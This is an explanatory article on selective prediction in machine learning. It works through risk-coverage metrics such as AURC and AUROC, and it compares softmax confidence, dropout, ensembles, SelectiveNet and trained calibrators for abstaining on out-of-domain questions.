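# Whether Learned Abstention Beats Raw Softmax Confidence on Out-of-Domain Questions

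## How a model that may decline to answer is scored

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system answers some inputs and declines others. It gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer when the score falls below a cut-off. Engineers working on character recognition studied the idea in the 1950s. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term selective classification for what others called classification with a reject option, and described its main trade-off, that the system answers less often but is right more often when it does.

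The probability that a language model already computes for its top answer can serve as a confidence score without extra training, data or computing time. Researchers have proposed many replacements that need one or more of these. Experiments are needed to tell whether those replacements still perform better on questions unlike the ones the model learned from, and the experiments rely on a few measures that are easy to misread.

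### From raw scores to a decision

A question-answering model might be asked when a bridge opened and have to pick its answer from the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, and engineers repainted it in 1958." The model gives each candidate phrase a raw score, called a logit, such as 4 for "1932", 2 for "1958" and 1 for "eight years". The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. The three powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A real model scores far more phrases, but the arithmetic is the same.

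Suppose a model's top answer to a question is "1932", with a softmax probability of 0.84. When a system uses this probability unchanged as its confidence, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) call it MaxProb in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*; other papers call it softmax response or maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the operator sets a threshold of 0.7, the system shows this answer, but it would abstain on a question whose best candidate reached only 0.5. Confidence can also come from other sources, and it need not be a probability, because the system only compares it with the threshold.

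At a given threshold, coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers, so abstentions do not count as errors. Suppose a model produces answers to ten questions, and an evaluator sorts them from highest to lowest confidence and marks them right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step adds one answer at a time.

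| Answers let in | Newest answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% |

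Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve usually rises with coverage, but not always steadily. Here, risk jumps to 25% at the fourth answer, then falls over the next two because both are correct.

### Turning the curve into one number

An operator with a fixed tolerance for error cares about one point on the curve. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of questions the system can answer while staying at or above that accuracy. At 80% accuracy the ten-answer model covers 60% of the questions, since its risk is 16.7% with six answers and 28.6% with seven. At 90% accuracy it covers only 30%. An evaluator calculates these figures from answers already marked, but an operator facing new questions doesn't know which answers are correct. For that reason *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction for identifying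 molecules, also checks on held-out data that the risk at a chosen threshold stays within the target.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarises performance across all thresholds. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define it as the average of the risks at all the thresholds. The ten risks in the table add up to 188.6%, so the AURC is 18.9%, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the risk an operator should expect after picking a target coverage uniformly at random. Few operators choose coverage that way, so coverage at a fixed accuracy is also useful.

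An AURC of 18.9% is hard to interpret without the AURCs of a perfect and a random confidence score for comparison. A perfect score would rank all six correct answers ahead of the four wrong ones. Risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then rise through 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, for an AURC of 11.3%. This is the lowest possible AURC on these ten answers, because full coverage includes all four errors. If the order were random, the expected risk at every coverage would equal the overall error rate, so the expected AURC would be 40%. The model's confidence is therefore much better than chance but well short of perfect.

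Papers compute the area in slightly different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides by the width of the coverage range, which would give 18.7% here. The area also depends on the size of the test set. Geifman and colleagues derive an approximation for the best possible AURC on a large set, r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. At 40% error it gives 9.4%, while the best possible AURC on ten questions is 11.3%. These gaps shrink as the test set grows, but they are large enough to distort comparisons between small test sets.

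AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is another measure of the ordering. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random scores achieve. The ten answers, six correct and four wrong, form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Three correct answers rank above the error in fourth place, five above the error in seventh, and all six above each of the last two. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

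### Only the order counts

These calculations use the confidence values only to sort the answers. Squaring or halving every confidence in the example would leave the order unchanged, and the operator could adjust the threshold to accept exactly the same answers. Any strictly increasing rescaling of a single score therefore leaves coverage at a fixed accuracy, AURC and AUROC unchanged. A rescaling that merges different values creates ties, which can change these metrics. Histogram binning, a popular way to repair confidence scores, replaces a fine-grained score with about ten possible values, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that it lowered AUROC.

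Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the confidence in "1932" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. When there are only two possible answers, the top probability depends only on the gap between their logits, so dividing by T preserves the order of the questions. With three or more, it depends on several gaps, and the order can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. A model assigns image A the probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B the probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so A ranks above B. At a temperature of 0.3, confidence in A rises to 0.59 and confidence in B to 0.77, so B ranks above A. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between logits, which helps B more because its top class has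 a larger lead over the next one.

Researchers disagree about how much this reordering helps. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of them, although models given a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared scores on three image networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to the way it reorders the answers. Both studies used images, so the size of the effects may not carry over to text. These results still imply that a temperature-scaled baseline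 differs slightly from raw MaxProb.

### What AURC mixes together

A model can have a low AURC because its confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones well, or simply because it makes few mistakes. Suppose a stronger model than the ten-answer one gets eight questions right and ranks its two errors fifth and eighth. Its AURC is 11.8%, far below the ten-answer model's 18.9%, because it makes fewer mistakes. But its confidence ranks its answers less well, with only 10 of its 16 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.83. Galil and colleagues give an extreme example of two models that assign every input the same confidence and so cannot rank at all. The one that is right 20% of the time has an AURC of 0.8, and the one that is right 80% of the time has an AURC of 0.2.

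Comparing AURCs may be enough for someone choosing a system to deploy, since the stronger model also covers more questions at 80% and at 90% accuracy, but the AURCs of two different models do not isolate the effect of a new confidence signal. Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC, which subtracts the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy. In the example, excess AURC is 7.6 points for the original model and 8.7 for the stronger one, so the original model, which ranks better, comes out ahead. This corrects only partly for accuracy. Galil and colleagues obtain excess values of 0.318 and 0.178 for the two models that cannot rank, so the more accurate one still looks better. Gu and Hopkins (2023) introduced another measure, refinement, in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. A further proposal, the prediction-rejection ratio, rescales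 the area so that random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1.

AURC also weights errors near the top of the list more heavily. An error in first place out of ten counts toward the risk at every coverage and adds 29.3 points to the AURC, while an error in last place adds 1 point. In the worked example, the single error in fourth place accounts for 11.0 of the 18.9 points. Two scores with the same accuracy and AUROC can therefore have different AURCs. Moving the four errors to places six to nine, with a correct answer last, would leave AUROC at 20/24 but lower AURC to 16.7%.

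Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is a defect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and worse ranking. The difference came from a few confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all questions, including those the system declined, before averaging over thresholds. In tests with 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this measure changed the top three methods on five of them. Small differences in AURC between methods therefore deserve little trust unless they also appear in other measures.

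AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it does not depend on how many answers are right. Suppose the ten-answer model had also got its eighth answer wrong, with the same confidence. Its accuracy would drop to 50% and its AURC would worsen to 22.2%, yet its AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92, because the new error ranks low in confidence, as errors should. Galil and colleagues reply that this objection is mostly artificial, because a real model that changed its answer would seldom keep exactly the same confidence. They did not see the effect among the models they tested. They add that a user does benefit from a model whose errors all rank at the bottom.

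The cleanest experiment keeps the answers fixed and changes only the confidence attached to them, so any difference in AURC comes from how the confidence scores order the answers. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when accuracy is equal, one score's ROC curve is at least as good as another's everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve is. When the curves cross, AURC and AUROC can still rank the two scores differently. Retraining the model changes its answers as well as its confidence, so AURC can improve for either reason.

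### Ranking, calibration and the effect of mixing domains

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its rate of success, so that 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right. Selective prediction requires only that right answers rank above wrong ones. Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can pick out its mistakes. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.5 gives 40% coverage with no errors.

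Calibration matters again when a test set has more than one source. Experiments in this field use three kinds of test data. In-domain data come from the same distribution as the training data, out-of-domain data come from a different dataset or subject, and researchers build adversarial data to trigger mistakes they know models make. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) uses all three. One of its models learns from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The paper tests this model in-domain on held-out SNLI pairs, out-of-domain on pairs from MNLI and DNLI, and on adversarial tests that include HANS.

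A mixed test set applies one threshold to in-domain and out-of-domain questions together, as a deployed product would if its users sometimes asked about unfamiliar topics. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and examined the answers with a MaxProb of about 0.6. About 80% of those answers were right on SQuAD questions, compared with about 45% on questions from other datasets. MaxProb may still rank answers well within each group, since higher confidence can go with better answers. In the mixture, however, an unfamiliar question at 0.6 ranks equally with a familiar one that is far more likely to be answered correctly, so miscalibration that differs between domains worsens the combined ranking. Rescaling all the scores in the same way cannot fix this, because one group's scores need to fall relative to the other's.

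Selective prediction differs from outlier detection, which tests whether an input differs from the training data. Abstaining on every outlier would discard correct answers, since the models that Kamath and colleagues trained still got around 40% to 50% of the questions right on most of the unfamiliar datasets. Selective prediction also differs from identifying unanswerable questions, whose answers are not in the passage, because it concerns questions that have an answer the model may miss. When Kamath and colleagues used a MaxProb threshold to identify unanswerable questions, they reached 53.1% accuracy, barely above the 48.9% from always making the most common choice.

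### The methods under comparison

The baseline is raw probability. For a model that chooses among labels or phrases, this is MaxProb, and for one that writes free text, it is sequence probability, the probability the model gives its whole generated answer. Neither measure needs data or computation beyond what produced the answer.

Test-time dropout runs the same model on the same question many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and combines the results. Kamath and colleagues used 30 runs per question, which multiplies the running time by 30.

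Changing the training loss requires extra work during training but doesn't increase running time. Label smoothing trains the model toward a blend of the possible labels instead of a single certain one, which discourages extreme probabilities. Error regularization adds a penalty whenever a wrong answer gets more confidence than a correct one, so it directly trains the model to rank correct answers above wrong ones by confidence.

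A calibrator is a separate small model that learns to predict whether the main model's answer is right. Here it is used to reorder answers, which it can do because it uses more information than the top softmax probability. Kamath and colleagues gave theirs seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. A probe is a calibrator that takes the main model's internal activations as input. Any calibrator needs a set of questions on which someone has already marked the main model's answers, and unfamiliar domains complicate the choice of those questions.

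Abstention training teaches the model to output "I don't know" instead of relying on a separate confidence score. The operator then has no threshold to adjust, so a test gives a single pair of coverage and risk values instead of a curve.

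## How the top softmax probability became the baseline

Engineers were thresholding a neural network's highest output long before deep learning. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe the rule as folklore and cite papers from 1995 and 2000 that used it to reject inputs. It became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, in which they measured how well it worked on images, text and speech and recommended comparing new detection methods with it.

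### The first tests on text

Hendrycks and Gimpel defined two tasks. In error detection, a score should rank a classifier's correct answers above its wrong ones, on test data that resembles the training data. In out-of-distribution detection, the score should rank inputs that resemble the training data above inputs that don't. They used the top softmax probability as the score in both tasks and measured each ranking with AUROC.

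The text experiments used small networks. One learned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Others learned to sort newsgroup posts or Reuters news stories by subject, and Hendrycks and Gimpel held back some subjects to serve as unfamiliar text. Another learned to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles.

| Training text | AUROC, right vs wrong answers | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, familiar vs unfamiliar |
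|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.82 | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.82 | Snippets by professional film critics | 0.94 |
| 15 newsgroups | 0.89 | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 0.89 | 2 other subjects | 0.92 |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 0.91 | 12 other subjects | 0.95 |
| Wall Street Journal | 0.96 | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Wall Street Journal | 0.96 | Weblogs | 0.61 |

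All the figures are above chance, but they vary widely. The weakest result came from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are. The tagger's top probability averaged 93% on weblog words.

The same experiments showed that the probabilities are poor measures of confidence when taken literally. The sentiment classifier's wrong answers had an average probability of 74%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Even so, the classifier gave a real digit a higher top probability than a noise image about 90% of the time.

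Neither task covers the case of a model answering questions in a new domain. The error-detection tests used only familiar text, and the tests with unfamiliar text measured only whether the score could be used to distinguish it from familiar text. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not check whether, for example, the film-review classifier's high-confidence predictions on product reviews were right more often than its low-confidence ones.

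They also trained an alternative to their own baseline, adding a decoder that reconstructs the network's input from its internal activations, and then a few layers that learn to tell clean training examples from artificially noised ones. On Chinese speech and on speech with background noise from sources such as trains and restaurants, this module raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, although it had trained on other kinds of noise. But the background noise hardly affected the speech classifier, whose error rate was 29.69% on clean recordings and averaged 30.43% on distorted ones. A system that abstained whenever the module detected noise would decline recordings that it could classify almost as well as clean ones.

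Other trained or adjusted scores soon did better than the top softmax probability at detecting unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) widened the gap between softmax scores on familiar and unfamiliar images, and reported that this cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the top softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

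### Why a network can be confident far from its training data

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, had already argued that people misread softmax outputs as confidence. They sketch a two-class classifier trained on a limited range of inputs. Outside that range, the network's function extrapolates to large values, which the softmax turns into a probability near 1.

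Suppose the gap between a network's two logits is 2x, and the training examples lie between x = −1 and x = 1. The top probability is 0.88 at x = 1, where the gap is 2, and 0.99995 at x = 5, where the gap is 10. The network is therefore far more confident at x = 5, where it has no training data, than anywhere in its training range. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is made of straight-line pieces, so far enough out in any direction the gaps between its logits change at a constant rate. The top probability then approaches 1 unless the leading logits change at the same rate.

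The argument shows that a model can be highly confident far from its training data, but not how often this happens with real text. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, unfamiliar text usually got lower top softmax probabilities than familiar text. The deeper problem is that many functions fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere, and a softmax output comes from only one of them. Test-time dropout and deep ensembles are meant to measure that disagreement.

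### Turning several predictions into one score

Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed test-time dropout, which leaves it on. They show that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so each run of the model is like sampling one function from those consistent with the data.

Each run produces a probability for every class, and the method averages these across runs. The mean form uses the highest average probability as confidence. The variance form gives higher confidence when the leading class's probability varies less between runs.

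The mean and variance forms can rank the same questions differently. Suppose five dropout runs give the leading answer to question A probabilities of 0.80, 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81, and give the leading answer to question B 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.96. The means are 0.80 for A and 0.84 for B, so the mean form ranks B higher. The variances are 0.0002 for A and 0.073 for B, so the variance form, which treats lower variance as higher confidence, ranks A higher. Dropout results in two papers may therefore be for different scores.

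Gal and Ghahramani demonstrate the idea by rotating a handwritten 1 in steps to make twelve images and running each through the network 100 times. The network classifies the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. On the ambiguous images in the middle, the probabilities from separate runs can spread all the way from 0 to 1, even when the winning class has a high softmax output. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that the system should ask a person for the label in such cases. The runs can happen in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, but they still multiply the computation.

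Geifman and El-Yaniv compared dropout variance with MaxProb, which they call softmax response, on image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On both CIFAR sets the two risk-coverage curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax response had an error rate of 10%, while dropout's was above 20%. Both scores ranked the same network's answers, so the difference comes only from the ordering. They defend softmax by arguing that only the ranking matters.

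Their paper also gives an algorithm for choosing the threshold. It searches a labelled sample for a cut-off that is guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, to keep the error rate below a target. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the system accepted 78.6% of test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so it does not carry over to a new domain. The dropout comparison also used in-domain images, and later comparisons on language tasks found no consistent advantage for dropout.

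Deep ensembles combine the predictions of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default, each starting from different random weights and using the full training set in a different order. The ensemble averages their probabilities for each class, and the highest average can serve as its confidence. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results, perhaps partly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

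Suppose three of five networks give an unfamiliar image a 0.90 probability of being a 3 and a 0.05 probability of being an 8, and the other two reverse these probabilities. The average for 3 is 0.56, so the ensemble is much less confident than any of its members. Averaging helps only when the networks disagree. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a digit-trained ensemble on letters, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

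"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" mixed digits and letters in one test and measured accuracy above each confidence threshold. Any answer to a letter is wrong, because the networks can only name digits. With dropout, accuracy stayed low even among the most confident answers, while ensembles were much more robust. Ensembles also make fewer errors overall. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five, so an ensemble's advantage in selective prediction comes partly from better answers and partly from better ranking of those answers by confidence.

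### What happens as the data shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared raw softmax, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian approximations on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

Every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on clean test images, but its calibration error grew considerably with distortion. On shifted advertising-click data, its probabilities were worse than the unscaled network's. The temperature comes from familiar validation data, so it can correct only the overconfidence present there. Ensembles held up best under heavy distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of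 larger ensembles. Extra size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage, since doubling the filters in the single and dropout networks did not help them at medium or high distortion.

For the text test, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the 20 Newsgroups subjects, where it reached 95.5% accuracy. They then mixed its test posts with posts from the other ten subjects, or with sentences from a general collection of text. Ensembles were clearly the most accurate at a given confidence threshold, and were the only method consistently more uncertain about posts from the other subjects. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than raw softmax did, and temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the other subjects.

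Two methods that need less computation did worse than raw softmax on text. One applied dropout only just before the network's last layer, and the other used a Bayesian approximation only in the last layer. Both gave more confident wrong answers, especially on the general text. Geifman and El-Yaniv had also applied dropout only at the last fully connected layer, which may partly explain why their dropout method did so badly on ImageNet.

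This is good evidence that ensembles can detect unfamiliar text, but weaker evidence about abstention on out-of-domain questions. None of the added text belonged to the ten subjects the network could predict, so every answer to it was wrong, and a method did well by lowering its confidence on all of it. In a new domain, a question-answering model can still get some answers right, and its confidence has to separate those from the wrong ones.

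### A network trained to reject

Dropout and ensembles get a score from networks trained only to answer. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network to answer and to abstain at the same time. They compare this to an exam in which students must answer five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

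SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head classifies the input. The selection head outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers when that number is above 0.5. The engineer chooses a target coverage, such as 80%, before training. The training loss is the average error on the inputs that the selection head accepts, plus a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall from the target coverage. Without that penalty, the network could lower its loss by accepting only a few easy inputs.

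The third head is used only in training, where it classifies every input, including those the selection head rejects. Without it, the network would focus on a subset of the examples before learning useful features, and would overfit. After training, the engineer adjusts the 0.5 threshold on unlabelled images to bring coverage closer to the target.

On the CIFAR-10 test set, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than softmax response or dropout at every reduced level of coverage.

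| Coverage | SelectiveNet error | Softmax response error | Dropout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |

At 70% coverage on a test set of 10,000 images, SelectiveNet makes about a quarter fewer errors than softmax response (about 22 instead of 29). However, SelectiveNet needs a separate training run for each target coverage, while an operator can change a softmax threshold at any time.

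We cannot judge the selection head from these figures, because SelectiveNet and the standard network give different answers. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) separated better classification from better selection by ignoring the selection head of a trained SelectiveNet and thresholding the softmax response of its prediction head. Softmax response selected better than the selection head, and they concluded that SelectiveNet's gains came from a better classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish answering from abstaining, for language models, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

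### Softmax in a 2026 image benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 methods with a single ordinary network on ImageNet. They measured selective prediction by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy as the system declines more and more images. The single network scored 92.7%, an ensemble of ten 93.5% and test-time dropout with 100 runs 92.1%. Subtracting these scores from 100% gives AURCs of roughly 7.3%, 6.5% and 7.9%.

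Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network, and two tied with it. Five of the six that beat it combine predictions from several networks or from many sampled sets of weights. The ensemble gained 0.8 points but took about 25 hours to train, against about 3 hours for one network. Its gain might have been larger with more varied members, since all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights. Temperature scaling lowered the score to 91.4% without changing any answers, so the loss came from ranking them in a different order.

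The baseline here may not be exactly MaxProb. Hofman and colleagues rank images by total uncertainty, which for a single network probably means the entropy of its softmax output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Entropy and MaxProb should usually give similar rankings, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the AUROCs of a measure closely related to entropy were highly correlated with those of MaxProb.

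The single network did less well at recognising images from outside ImageNet. Its AUROC for telling ImageNet images apart from close-up photographs of textures and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist was 0.779, against 0.820 for the ensemble and 0.780 for dropout. The selective-prediction test used only ImageNet images, so the benchmark does not measure how well any of these scores separates right from wrong answers after a change of domain.

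## A trained calibrator beats softmax confidence on mixed-domain questions

Kamath and colleagues built what they believed was the first test in language processing of selective prediction under a change of domain. The system is not told which questions are unfamiliar. At 80% accuracy, their model could answer 48.2% of a mixed set of questions when it used MaxProb as its confidence score, and 56.1% when it used a small trained calibrator. The size of that gain depends heavily on how the test mixes domains.

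### Known and unknown domains

In the experiments, BERT-base, a language model from Google, was trained on SQuAD, and five other datasets served as unfamiliar domains. In all six datasets, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and the model must pick out the right phrase. The datasets differ in where their questions and passages come from. Kamath's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (2020), also gives the average passage lengths.

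| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Average passage length (tokens) | Accuracy of the SQuAD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers who saw the passage | Wikipedia | 137 | 81.0% |
| Natural Questions | Google searches by real users | Wikipedia | 153 | 42.8% |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers asked for questions that combine two paragraphs | Wikipedia | 232 | 44.9% |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | 599 | 40.5% |
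| SearchQA | Clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | 749 | 18.0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Web snippets | 784 | 48.4% |

An answer counts as right only if it matches an accepted answer exactly.

Developers can't foresee every kind of question users will ask, but they can collect examples of some unfamiliar kinds. Kamath and colleagues therefore separate two sorts of out-of-domain data. Known out-of-domain data are 2,000 labelled questions that the developer may use to build the system, all from one of the five unfamiliar datasets. Unknown out-of-domain data come from a different one of the five and appear only in the test. The main results average over all 20 ways to choose the two datasets, but these pairings are not independent tests, because only five datasets serve as the unknown domain.

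Each test set contains 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown domain. BERT gets about 81% of the SQuAD questions right and, on average, about 39% of the others, so its overall accuracy is about 60%.

The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It uses the seven features listed earlier. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known out-of-domain questions, and tuned its settings on another 400 of each. They held the SQuAD questions out of BERT's own training because a model makes unusually few mistakes on examples it was trained on. To measure how much the known out-of-domain data contribute, they also trained a calibrator on the same total number of examples, all from SQuAD.

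### What each method gained

The methods in the table below all rank the same answers from the same model. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over MaxProb that each method achieves. MaxProb has an AURC of 20.54 and a perfect ranking of these answers would have 9.64, so the possible improvement is 10.90 points. The calibrator with known out-of-domain data lowers the AURC to 18.47, an improvement of 2.07 points, or 19% of what is possible.

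| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% | 12% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known domain | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% | 19% |
| Dropout mean | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% | 20% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD only | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% | 25% |
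| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD and known domain | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 30% |
| Best possible | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% | 100% |

The model answers 59.9% of the test questions correctly, so if 20% of accepted answers can be wrong, the maximum coverage is 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9%. A perfect confidence score would reach this maximum by accepting all the right answers before any wrong ones. Even the strongest method closes less than a third of the gap between softmax confidence and this maximum.

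Dropout averaging does as well as the calibrator and needs no labelled questions. Its AURC is 0.12 points better than that of the calibrator with known data, a difference too small to matter. A developer with computing time to spare could therefore skip the labelling. A developer who can only query the model for its probabilities could still train the calibrator but could not use dropout, which requires access to the model's internals.

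When Kamath and colleagues used the variance across the 30 dropout runs instead of the average, AURC rose to 28.13 and coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.5%, far worse than plain MaxProb.

Combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. A calibrator that uses averaged dropout probabilities, with the variance as an extra feature, reaches 17.31. Most of its advantage at high accuracy doesn't depend on the known domain, since the version trained on SQuAD alone covers 34.3% of the questions at 90% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for the version that also uses known-domain data.

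A developer with 2,000 labelled questions from another domain could also use them to train BERT itself. This lowered MaxProb's AURC only to 19.61 and raised its coverage at 80% accuracy only to 51.8%. The calibrator's AURC of 18.47 is 1.14 points better, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that the 95% confidence interval for this advantage is 1.01 to 1.69 points. They repeated the comparison with fewer and more of these questions, and the calibrator did better each time. The margin narrows when both methods use dropout, with the retrained model's AURC of 17.72 being 0.41 points worse than the best calibrator's.

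### Why one threshold fails on two domains

BERT's MaxProb is lower on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD questions, but not by enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. A MaxProb of 0.6 goes with about 80% accuracy on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. To see how this affects a system with a single threshold, suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two domains, A and B, and gives every answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6.

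| Domain | Confidence | Answers | Share right | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| B | 0.9 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| B | 0.6 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 |

An operator who wants to answer half the questions with one threshold has to accept every answer with 0.9 confidence. Of those 100 answers, 47.5 + 30 = 77.5 are right, for an accuracy of 77.5%. A selector that can tell the domains apart would accept all of domain A, because even the less confident answers in domain A are right more often than the confident answers in domain B. It would get 47.5 + 40 = 87.5 answers right, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

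Within each domain, both selectors rank answers the same way, with those at 0.9 above those at 0.6. The calibrator's gain comes entirely from how it ranks one domain's answers against the other's. If all the questions came from A, or all from B, the two selectors would perform the same.

The difference is even larger for an operator who requires 80% accuracy. The single threshold cannot reach that level, because its best group of answers is only 77.5% right. The domain-aware selector can accept all of A and up to 37.5 of the answers from B at confidence 0.9 before accuracy drops below 80%. It covers 137.5 of the 200 questions, or 69%.

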